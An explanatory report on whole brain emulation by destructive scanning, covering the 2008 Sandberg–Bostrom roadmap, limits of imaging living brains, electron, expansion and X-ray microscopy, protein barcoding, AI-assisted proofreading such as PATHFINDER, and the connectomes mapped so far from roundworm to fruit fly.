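# Whole brain emulation by destructive scanning: feasibility, speed and forecasts

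## What is whole brain emulation, and why would it destroy the brain?

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. In the version researchers discuss most, technicians would preserve a brain chemically after death, cut it into slices far thinner than a hair, image every slice finely enough to show the connections between single nerve cells, and use the images to build a computer model that behaves as the original brain did. Nobody has emulated the brain of any animal. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a 2025 survey of the field, names four things that an emulation has to include, which no existing model combines: a wiring diagram, the relevant hormones and non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use.

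People who study the long-term future care about emulation mainly because software can be copied. One emulated engineer could become ten thousand for the price of the hardware, and each copy might run faster than a biological brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, and that even a low probability of this justifies studying it. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a more specific hope that emulations could increase the supply of trusted human thinking while companies build AI systems more capable than people. Schons came to the subject with the related idea that brains might pass human values on to AI, but is now less sure of it because AI has advanced so fast. Neuroscientists tend to have nearer-term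 goals, such as using an emulated brain for experiments that no living animal would survive.

### Neurons, synapses and their sizes

Brains process information largely through neurons, or nerve cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that carry incoming signals towards the body, and an axon, a long thin fibre that carries signals away from it. When its inputs push it past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

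The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The best figure is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. Neurons recorded in patients typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at baseline, and some in the cortex average 10 to 20 times a second or more during a task.

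Sandberg and Bostrom put the brain's thinnest axons, and the thin necks that attach many synapses to their dendrite, at around 50 nanometres wide or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An image needs several pixels across such a fibre, or whoever traces it will lose it among its neighbours. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gives a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of about 15 nanometres a side, and the later essay gives 10. At 10 nanometres, a human brain is about 17 million voxels long from front to back.

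### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, so a program could simulate what a person says without reproducing anything that goes on in the person's head. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the system's internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

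Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information, since a great many different brains could have written it. Recording everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime would help less than one might expect. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a recording would come to less than 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, while a brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths. That is less than two bits per synapse, with nothing left over to specify which neurons each synapse joins.

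The 2008 roadmap also gives the distinction in mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x*(*t*) that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and that produces outputs by a rule *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system has its own state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the first system if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first system if *F* also equals the first system's update rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A giant look-up table of correct outputs would simulate the first system but not emulate it.

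Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in very slightly different states soon behave differently. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than that noise. Such an emulation would not match the original exactly, but would behave in a way the original might well have.

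How much has to be in a model before it counts as an emulation at all? On the survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues set five conditions for what they call a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of single synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, units without shape that add up their inputs and fire.
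- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

The website defines "whole brain" as 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, while the full report requires 90 per cent of the neurons. Either way, the bar for an emulation is fairly low. The five conditions do not mention plasticity, so a model whose synapses never changed, and which therefore could not form lasting memories, might still qualify. A model that qualifies is only a candidate, and someone must still compare its predictions with a real brain to see whether it is accurate. Schons's guide sets a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must also have neurons with several electrical compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body.

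### The 2008 roadmap

Most later work starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's document, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It divides the task into three stages. The first is to scan a brain. The second is to interpret the scan by tracing the cells, finding the synapses, and estimating a value for every parameter in the model. The third is to run the model on a computer, together with a simulated body and surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, treating recording activity in living brains as equal in importance to mapping and modelling. They argue that a wiring diagram leaves many parameters open, so modellers need recordings to set those parameters and to check the result.

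The roadmap also has a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. Levels 4 to 10 each include the previous level.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as connected modules |
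| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
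| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A model at level 2 needs little computing power, but its builder has to know what each brain area computes, and nobody does. At level 10 the physics is well understood, but the computation may be infeasible. In an informal poll in 2007, most of the workshop's participants settled on levels 4 to 6, using voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 is the least that could capture what is specific to an individual, and that level 6 or finer is probably necessary to capture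 everything that ion channels and proteins contribute. The poll is weak evidence, but not much has replaced it, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions that whole brain emulation depends on. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable parts must not affect behaviour. Knowing the brain's components and how they interact must be enough, without understanding the whole. There must be scale separation, meaning a level below which finer detail doesn't affect behaviour, and critics contest this assumption most. People must be able to understand the components at that level well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the model. Finally, emulating the brain and some parts of the body must be enough. The list includes no strong claim about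 consciousness, because they think an emulation could behave correctly, and even do a job, whether or not it was conscious.

They also distinguish two goals. A "species generic" emulation behaves and learns like a human, but not necessarily a particular one. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since their builders will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. An individual emulation needs a scan of the specific brain being emulated.

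### Why not scan a living brain?

A scanner that left its subject alive would have to image through about 150 millimetres of tissue or enter the brain. It would also have to keep its energy low enough to be harmless, cope with the brain's movement, and avoid altering the mental state it was recording. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that, among methods that stay outside the head, only magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could meet these requirements even in principle.

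MRI can scan the whole brain, but its resolution is far too coarse. The most powerful human scanners that Zanichelli and colleagues describe map brain activity in voxels of roughly half a millimetre, each of which would hold more than a hundred trillion of the 10-nanometre voxels that a synapse map needs. Better magnets will not close the gap, because each doubling of the resolution cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight, and the random drift of water molecules in living tissue imposes a limit that the 2008 roadmap puts at 7.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Experimenters have reached about 3.5 micrometres with tiny coils, very strong field gradients and 30-hour exposures, but that is still hundreds of times too coarse. A living brain would also move during such a long scan. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, at least two thousand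 times the width of a thin axon, and breathing shifts it further.

Light microscopes have the opposite problem. They resolve single cells easily but cannot image deep into the brain, because tissue scatters light. Two-photon microscopy avoids some of the scattering by using infrared light. Each infrared photon carries so little energy that a fluorescent molecule glows only when two strike it almost together, which in practice happens only at the focus. This method reaches 600 to 800 micrometres into the cortex of a mouse, and three-photon microscopy reaches 1 to 1.3 millimetres. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high and 140 wide, so both methods would image only a thin outer layer. Even there, they could not trace the wiring, because an ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 200 nanometres. These instruments are good for watching neurons fire, usually in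 animals genetically engineered so that their active neurons glow.

X-rays penetrate well and can resolve fine structure, but the dose needed kills cells. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which yeast cells died above about a million X-ray photons per square micrometre, a lower dose than an X-ray microscope delivers at 50-nanometre resolution.

The remaining options work inside the living brain. One proposal would place a trillion microscopic machines in or on the neurons and link them with a network of fibres. By the roadmap's estimate, the fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct its flow. Another proposal would replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts while the person went on using it. Sandberg and Bostrom do not call either idea impossible. But they argue that any technology good enough for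 gradual replacement could also scan a brain by taking it apart, which is easier, so the destructive method would probably come first.

The same limits apply to attempts to model a living person's brain and keep the model up to date. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* argues that progress depends on how much of a person's living brain researchers can observe, no matter how many cells a computer can simulate.

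Most of these obstacles disappear when the brain is dead. Fixed tissue does not move, and the dose does not have to be kept safe. Cutting can expose any part of the brain, so depth no longer matters, and the imaging can take years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain very hard but not fundamentally limited, whereas they expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible.

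Scanning a fixed brain cannot recover the pattern of neural firing at the moment of death, because its neurons no longer fire. Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need that pattern. Similarly, a person can lose consciousness under deep anaesthesia and wake up the same person. If an emulation does need the pattern, most proposed scanning methods would fail.

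## How is a brain cut up and imaged?

Fresh brain tissue is soft, watery and almost transparent, and it begins to decay soon after death. Before mapping it under a microscope, technicians have to stop the decay, make the cells visible and harden the tissue enough to handle it. Most of this work so far has used tissue from mice and flies, usually in pieces much smaller than a whole mouse brain.

### Fixing, staining and embedding

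The first step is fixation, in which aldehydes, usually formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, bind neighbouring proteins together and lock the cells' structure in place. The surest way to deliver them is through the blood vessels. The experimenter anaesthetises a mouse and pumps fixative into its heart, and the fixative spreads through the brain within minutes. Small pieces of tissue can soak in fixative instead. For *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025) cut most of their samples as slices 0.6 millimetres thick and left them in cold fixative overnight. Fixation changes the tissue slightly, since it does not preserve the exact shape of the fluid-filled gaps between cells.

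Fixed tissue shows almost no contrast in an electron microscope because it consists mostly of light atoms, which barely deflect electrons. Researchers therefore stain it with heavy metals. Bosch and colleagues soaked their slices in osmium, which binds to the fatty membranes around cells, then in a linking chemical that holds more osmium, then in osmium again, and finally in uranium and lead. Membranes and synapses then appear dark against a pale background.

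The last step is embedding. A series of alcohol baths removes the water, and further baths with rising concentrations of liquid epoxy resin replace the alcohol. Three days at 70°C then harden the resin into a plastic block with the tissue inside.

All these chemicals have to diffuse into the tissue, which limits the size of the block. Zanichelli and colleagues report that samples about a millimetre thick now give reliable results, but that larger brains are harder to cut into smooth millimetre slabs. A human brain would need well over a hundred such slabs, and every axon that crossed from one slab to the next would have to be matched up afterwards.

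### Electron microscopes

An electron beam has a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so it can resolve much finer detail. But electrons penetrate at most a few hundred nanometres of tissue, so mapping anything thicker requires cutting or grinding it away layer by layer.

The oldest approach is serial-section transmission electron microscopy. A diamond knife cuts the block into ultrathin slices, and an electron beam passes through each slice to form an image. Allen Institute researchers cut a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into more than 25,000 slices, according to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that the complete map of a fruit fly's brain was built from 21 million images. Newer systems carry the slices through the microscope on a continuous tape, which greatly reduces handling.

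Scanning electron microscopes work from the surface instead. A focused beam sweeps across the tissue while a detector collects the electrons that come back. This means that the microscope can image the face of a solid block, remove a thin layer and image the new face. Zanichelli and colleagues describe four main ways of combining cutting and imaging:

| Method | How it reaches the next layer | Layer thickness | Main weakness |
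|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-section transmission | A knife cuts all the slices in advance | 30–100 nm | Slices can tear, fold or go missing |
| Array tomography (scanning) | A knife cuts all the slices in advance, onto a wafer or tape | 30–50 nm | Slices can go missing; depth resolution is coarse |
| Serial block-face (scanning) | A knife inside the microscope shaves the block | 25–100 nm | The knife destroys each layer, so nobody can image it again |
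| Focused ion beam (scanning) | A beam of gallium ions grinds the surface away | 5–20 nm | Slow over large areas; the surface grows uneven |

Ion-beam milling gives the finest depth resolution. Its voxels can be as small in depth as in width, which makes it easier to follow a thin axon whichever way it runs. Over hundreds of micrometres, though, operators have to stop periodically to flatten the surface. For larger samples, they can cut the block into slabs with a heated knife and mill each slab separately.

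Missing slices cause many of the errors that people later have to correct by hand. At 20 nanometres per image, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images. If a few consecutive slices are missing, a thin axon can reappear next to several others that look just like it. Software now aligns neighbouring images very well, with genuine misalignments in as few as 0.06 per cent of image pairs in some datasets, but it cannot restore tissue that the knife has ruined. Imaging runs also last for months, which leaves plenty of time for faults to occur.

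The other problem is speed. Multi-beam scanning microscopes split the electron beam so that each part scans its own patch of tissue. Zeiss had a 61-beam machine by 2015, and its current ones have 91 beams. Each beam records about 40 million voxels a second, giving the machine a peak rate of 3.6 billion. After downtime and sample changes, the long-run average falls to between 100 and 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even at the upper figure, twenty of these microscopes would need about four years of continuous work to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at 10 nanometres. A human brain, at about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels, would take one microscope roughly 190,000 years at the same rate.

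A different kind of electron microscope might be much faster. In photoemission electron microscopy, ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of the surface of a slice, and a camera records a wide area at once instead of scanning it point by point. A grant abstract, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, describes a first demonstration that such a microscope can image synapses, and a design meant to reach a billion voxels a second. In *Mapping the Brain's Wiring Diagram at Industrial Scale*, the neuroscientist Bobby Kasthuri says the method is more than 300 times faster and cheaper than existing ones. That is a developer's figure, and it would be more informative if it were compared with a specific microscope and supported by a large mapped volume.

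### What electron microscopy cannot show

Electron microscopes produce greyscale images of structure. At a synapse, an expert can see the packets of neurotransmitter on one side, the dense patch of protein on the other, and the size of the contact. The image does not directly show which neurotransmitter the packets contain, which receptors sit in the dense patch, or which ion channels line the membrane nearby. These molecules help determine how strongly and how quickly one neuron affects another, so a modeller with only the image has to guess them.

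A synapse's appearance can inform these guesses. Synapses that excite the receiving neuron usually have a thicker dense patch than those that inhibit it, and Bosch and colleagues mention algorithms that predict a synapse's chemical type from its appearance. Gap junctions, channels about 2 nanometres wide that connect cells electrically without any neurotransmitter, are harder to identify. Most electron-microscope maps leave them out because detecting them reliably takes unusually high resolution.

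### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes can show specific molecules, since antibodies can carry a fluorescent dye to almost any protein, but their resolution is limited. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, compensates by enlarging the tissue. The experimenter grows a water-absorbing gel throughout the sample, anchors the cells' molecules to it, and adds water. The gel swells evenly and moves the molecules apart.

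Early versions enlarged tissue about fourfold, too little to trace every neuron in a dense tangle. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, reached about sixteenfold with a method they named LICONN. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter perfuses a mouse with formaldehyde and acrylamide, a building block of the gel, then cuts the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick.
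2. Chemicals called epoxides stabilise the proteins and attach anchor points to them.
3. A first gel forms throughout the slice and bonds to the anchors.
4. Detergent and 100 minutes at 95°C loosen the tissue so that it no longer resists stretching. In water, it swells about fourfold.
5. Antibodies can now label chosen proteins.
6. A second gel holds the sample at its new size while a third, swellable gel forms inside it. More water brings the total to about sixteenfold.
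7. A fluorescent dye stains all proteins, which makes the outline and contents of every cell visible.

Once the tissue has been expanded, an ordinary confocal microscope with a resolution of about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth can resolve details of about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues scanned roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at 17 million voxels a second.

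To check that people could follow neurons in these images, the experimenters used mice in which a few neurons make a green fluorescent protein. Two tracers followed 37 stretches of axon without seeing the green signal, and the experimenters then compared the traces with that signal. The tracers took a wrong path once in 880 micrometres of axon. They also found 259 of 289 dendritic spines, the small protrusions where most excitatory synapses sit. Software trained on the data did about as well as it does on electron-microscope images. In *A new light on neural connections* (2025), Januszewski and Jain, two of the Google researchers involved, say that the approach works as well as electron microscopy. That seems fair for tracing accuracy, but the largest electron-microscope datasets cover about a thousand times more tissue.

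The antibody labels supply some of the missing chemistry. In the same images as the wiring, Tavakoli and colleagues located proteins that mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses, a component of a glutamate receptor, one type of calcium channel, and the protein that forms gap junctions between astrocytes (a kind of non-neuronal cell). Along eleven dendrites, the labels showed that about 90 per cent of the inputs were excitatory and 10 per cent inhibitory, which agrees with electron-microscope studies. Expansion also makes the labels more precise, because an antibody about 10 nanometres long spans less than one nanometre of the original tissue after sixteenfold expansion.

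The number of proteins that can be labelled this way is limited, because a microscope can separate only a few colours at a time and the heat treatment damages some proteins so badly that antibodies no longer recognise them. One way around the colour limit is to predict labels instead of imaging them. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict two synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and it located excitatory synapses with a score of 0.92, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. This saves imaging time, but a predicted label adds no chemical information beyond what the structure already implies. Another way is to wash out one set of antibodies and apply the next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that imaged more than 20 proteins in one sample with this method. Whether 20 is enough depends on how much molecular detail an emulation needs, and Schons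 raises the possibility that it could need hundreds. Antibodies also show only where a protein is and don't measure how well it works.

Expansion stretches tissue slightly unevenly, and its success varies between batches of one gel ingredient. Across four repeats, the expansion factor averaged 15.4 with a standard deviation of 1.7. An error of one standard deviation, about 11% in length, becomes an error of about a third in volume. That would matter if a modeller estimated a synapse's strength from its size and the laboratory had not measured the expansion of each gel.

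The microscope's lens reaches only 600 micrometres into the gel, or about 40 micrometres of original tissue, but slicing the gel between rounds of imaging gives access to deeper tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged the top of a gel, sliced off most of what they had imaged, and continued downwards. Each cut passed through a region they had already imaged, so nothing was lost. Twelve rounds covered a depth of 205 micrometres.

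Speed is the main obstacle. At LICONN's rate, one microscope would need nearly 400 years to scan a mouse brain, which would swell to about two litres when expanded. These microscopes are much cheaper than multi-beam electron microscopes, so a laboratory could run many in parallel. Light-sheet microscopes are faster because they illuminate a whole plane of the gel at once. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes one that imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb in ten days, or about 700 million voxels a second, after only twofold expansion. The images were good enough to reconstruct axons, but not some of the dendrites and synapses. The paper assumes that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough for a full connectome. If so, and if the speed held up, one such microscope could image a mouse brain in about five years.

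### Protein barcodes

All the methods described so far identify a neuron by tracing it from one end to the other without a break. The tracing no longer has to be unbroken if every neuron contains a barcode, which is its own combination of marker proteins. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap, and detect when it has joined pieces of different neurons.

An early version, Brainbow (2007), mixed red, green and blue fluorescent proteins in random proportions and produced about 100 distinguishable colours. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, released a much larger system called PRISM in October 2025. In PRISM, harmless viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the brain. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and fills with the corresponding proteins. After death, technicians expand the tissue fivefold, stain for the proteins a few at a time,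 and record which ones each piece of neuron contains.

Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 262,144 possible codes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so hundreds of them would share each code even if the codes were evenly spread. This overlap is a limited problem because software only has to distinguish between pieces that could plausibly belong together, and their position rules out most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of a human brain's neurons would share a code with a neuron they connect to. They consider that better than the current error rates of electron microscopy.

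PRISM scanned about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, ten times the volume of the LICONN scan. It made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than tracing with a single colour, and bridged gaps of hundreds of micrometres, equivalent to thousands of missing slices.

The hard part is getting the barcodes into the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells when injected into the blood, but a whole-brain map needs nearly all of them. The proteins also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon may appear to carry a slightly different code from the cell body. A more basic difficulty in copying a particular person is that neurons must be alive to make the proteins. Engineered viruses would have to reach almost every neuron in the person's brain before death, and a brain that is already fixed cannot be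 barcoded this way.

### X-rays

X-rays pass through millimetres or even centimetres of tissue, so they might be able to image thick blocks with little or no cutting. But resolution improves only with the fourth root of the radiation dose, so an image five times sharper takes 625 times as much radiation, and at high doses the sample deforms and then disintegrates.

To address this, Bosch and colleagues cooled the sample to about −180°C, replaced the usual embedding resin with a tougher epoxy from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and used an existing algorithm to correct for the remaining deformation. Tissue in ordinary resin began to lose mass above 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> gray (about 5 gray is enough to kill a person), while tissue in the tougher resin kept its fine structure after more than 10<sup>10</sup> gray.

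Bosch and colleagues used ptychography, in which a narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each position. A computer works out what structure would have produced those patterns, and combines views from hundreds of angles into a three-dimensional image. The best resolution was 38 nanometres. To test whether this was enough to find synapses, they imaged the same tissue again with ion-beam milling and electron microscopy. In a sample imaged at a lower dose, annotators who saw only the X-ray images recognised 225 of the 338 synapses that the electron microscope showed. Results at the higher dose tended to be better, but came from very few synapses.

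A third of the synapses is far too many to miss for an emulation, and the imaged volumes are tiny. The 38-nanometre image covered about 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres, a billionth of a mouse brain. Such scans take several days, according to DI Europe's *X-Rays Enable High-Resolution 3D Brain Mapping at PSI*, although an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron (the particle accelerator that produces the X-rays) should supply up to 100 times as many usable X-rays. The upgraded beamline received its first X-rays in July 2025. An older technique, holographic tomography, has imaged a much larger volume, about 300 × 200 × 1,000 micrometres, at a resolution of slightly under 100 nanometres.

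Thick blocks also run into a limit on focus. An X-ray microscope keeps only a certain depth of tissue sharp, and that depth shrinks with the square of the resolution:

depth of focus = 5.4 × (resolution)<sup>2</sup> / wavelength

*Beyond the depth-of-focus limit in connectomics* calculates that the depth of focus is 59 micrometres at a resolution of 20 nanometres and a typical high X-ray energy. A mouse brain is about a centimetre long, so much of it would be blurred. Software may be able to correct for this. The alternative is to cut the brain into slabs tens of micrometres thick, which would still take only about a thousandth as many cuts as electron microscopy.

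A flat slab is hard to image from every side because X-rays entering edge-on have to cross its whole width. Laminography avoids edge-on views by rotating the slab about a tilted axis, but this leaves some information unmeasured and smears fine structures vertically. Fang, Levitan and colleagues (*Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging via Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging*, 2026) released what they believe is the first nanoscale dataset of mouse brain made this way with ptychography. They filled in the missing information with a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates pictures, trained on complete X-ray images of other brain tissue. On simulated data it cut the error by nearly 75 per cent compared with the standard method, and it restored synapses that had been too blurred to see.

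This is a concern for anyone who wants to copy an individual brain, because the model fills in what brain tissue usually looks like and may add a plausible synapse that the original brain did not have. Fang and colleagues reduce the risk by repeatedly checking the image against the real measurements, and they map where repeated reconstructions disagree. But they cannot directly check the unmeasured part, and they found that the method did less well on real data than on simulated data.

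FocalPlane (2026) sets X-ray imaging the practical target of scanning a volume of interest within a single synchrotron booking, usually less than a week. In the Francis Crick Institute's *Can X-rays reveal how the brain is wired?* (2026), Andreas Schaefer, one of the leaders of the X-ray work, aims for a resolution below 20 nanometres across several millimetres of mouse brain, and thinks that a whole mouse brain could follow "in a few years". Even several millimetres would be an enormous jump from 10 micrometres. Synchrotrons can already image an entire adult human brain, as Dejea, Brunet and colleagues did in *Evolution of hierarchical phase-contrast tomography on the European Synchrotron beamlines* (2026), but the resolution is about a micrometre at best, which is far too coarse for synapses.

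Combining X-rays with expansion might make scanning faster. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) notes that the fastest synchrotron methods scan up to half a cubic millimetre a minute with voxels of 0.3 micrometres. In tissue expanded sixteenfold, each voxel would cover about 19 nanometres of the original brain, and one beamline could scan a whole expanded mouse brain in about eight years. So far, experiments have produced enough contrast in expanded tissue to see cell bodies, which are hundreds of times larger than the gap at a synapse.

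## Which brains have been mapped, and what would a human brain cost?

Imaging a brain produces a stack of unlabelled grey pictures. To make a connectome, people or software must work out which outlines belong to the same cell and where the cells form synapses. In mammals, this work has so far cost much more than the imaging, so cost estimates for a mouse or human brain depend heavily on how much of it software can do.

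### Segmentation and proofreading

People once traced every neuron by hand, which took an average of about 11.2 hours per neuron in early large reconstructions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Software now makes the first attempt by assigning every voxel to a cell, a step called segmentation. One widely used program, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and repeatedly estimates which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. The filled region spreads along the neuron's branches until it meets the membrane on every side.

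Segmentation makes two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, so the synapses on a severed branch can't be matched to their neuron. A merge error joins parts of different neurons, so the map shows connections that the brain never had. Merges tend to do more damage, because a single one can spoil two large neurons, so developers usually set the software to favour splits over merges. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes the usual procedure. The software first divides the imaged tissue into too many fragments, with almost no false merges, and then joins the fragments into more complete cells. To make false merges rarer still, the researchers produced a second, independent set of fragments and combined it with the first.

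Proofreaders then correct the remaining errors. They look at each neuron in three dimensions for signs of error, such as an axon that ends abruptly or a cell with two cell bodies, and go back to the images to find the mistake.

According to Schons, proofreading a neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly and 40 hours or more for a mouse, whose neurons are much larger and have more branches. The fly figure fits the largest finished map, of a male fly's nervous system. Proofreading that map took an estimated 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes for each of its 166,691 neurons, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

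The mouse figure of 40 hours is an estimate for proofreading the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this work would cost about $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour, and that a customer of a reconstruction service might pay $500 to $1,000. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 1.4 million working years. The true figure should be lower because many neurons are simpler than pyramidal cells, but no plausible correction would make the work affordable.

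### What PATHFINDER changed

In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that does much of the proofreading. It generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second neural network, which takes in a larger region of tissue, then scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron, and the system rejects joins that score low. Google trained this network on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked, from which it learned the normal branching patterns, curves and proportions of neurons.

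According to Zanichelli and colleagues, PATHFINDER sped up proofreading 84-fold. Schons gives the resulting speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, the speed before PATHFINDER was about 800 cubic micrometres an hour. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so the time needed to proofread one cubic millimetre falls from about 625 working years to about seven and a half.

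In 2019 Motta and colleagues mapped a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 × 90 × 60 micrometres in about 4,000 person-hours, or roughly 120 cubic micrometres per person-hour. This earlier project gives some idea of the longer trend, but the comparison is loose because projects differ in image quality, computing power and how complete they want the neurons to be.

The 84-fold gain also comes from unusually good images, made by combining ion-beam milling with a multi-beam microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues would want it repeated on other datasets and other kinds of microscope before calling it a step change. The software relies on what is typical of neurons, so it may reject a correct join in an unusual one. Like the AI restoration of X-ray images, it could therefore hide what is peculiar to one brain.

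Smaller improvements are also making proofreading cheaper. In a newer set of images from the mouse hippocampus, proofreaders worked five times as efficiently on one difficult type of axon, which would cut the cost of proofreading a neuron from $400 to about $80. Each neuron that people correct also becomes training data for the next version of the software. The protein barcodes described in the previous section would make much of this proofreading unnecessary.

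### The maps so far

| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | 1986 | About 300 | Several thousand | Complete, by hand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 | Complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | More than 50 million | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025; journal publication 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million detected | Complete |
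| Zebrafish larva, brain | Unfinished in September 2026 | More than 70,000 | Not yet known | Under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million detected | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | 150 million detected | 104 neurons at release |

The first connectome was of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published it in 1986 as a 340-page paper, after tracing every neuron by hand in electron-microscope images. The map combined data from eight worms, which was possible because the layout of the nervous system varies little from worm to worm. The project cost roughly $5 million in today's money, or about $16,500 per neuron. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, covering both sexes and five stages of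 development.

For decades nobody mapped anything much larger. When researchers finished mapping the brain of a fruit fly larva, Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons* listed only three other animals with complete connectomes, all small: a roundworm, a larval sea squirt and a larval marine worm.

The "hemibrain", released in 2020, mapped about a third of the adult fly's brain, including more than 20,000 neurons and about 20 million synapses, as Scientific American's *Largest Brain Wiring Diagram to Date Is Published* reported. FlyWire published the first map of a whole adult fly brain in October 2024. Its scientists and experienced proofreaders had been correcting an AI segmentation since 2019.

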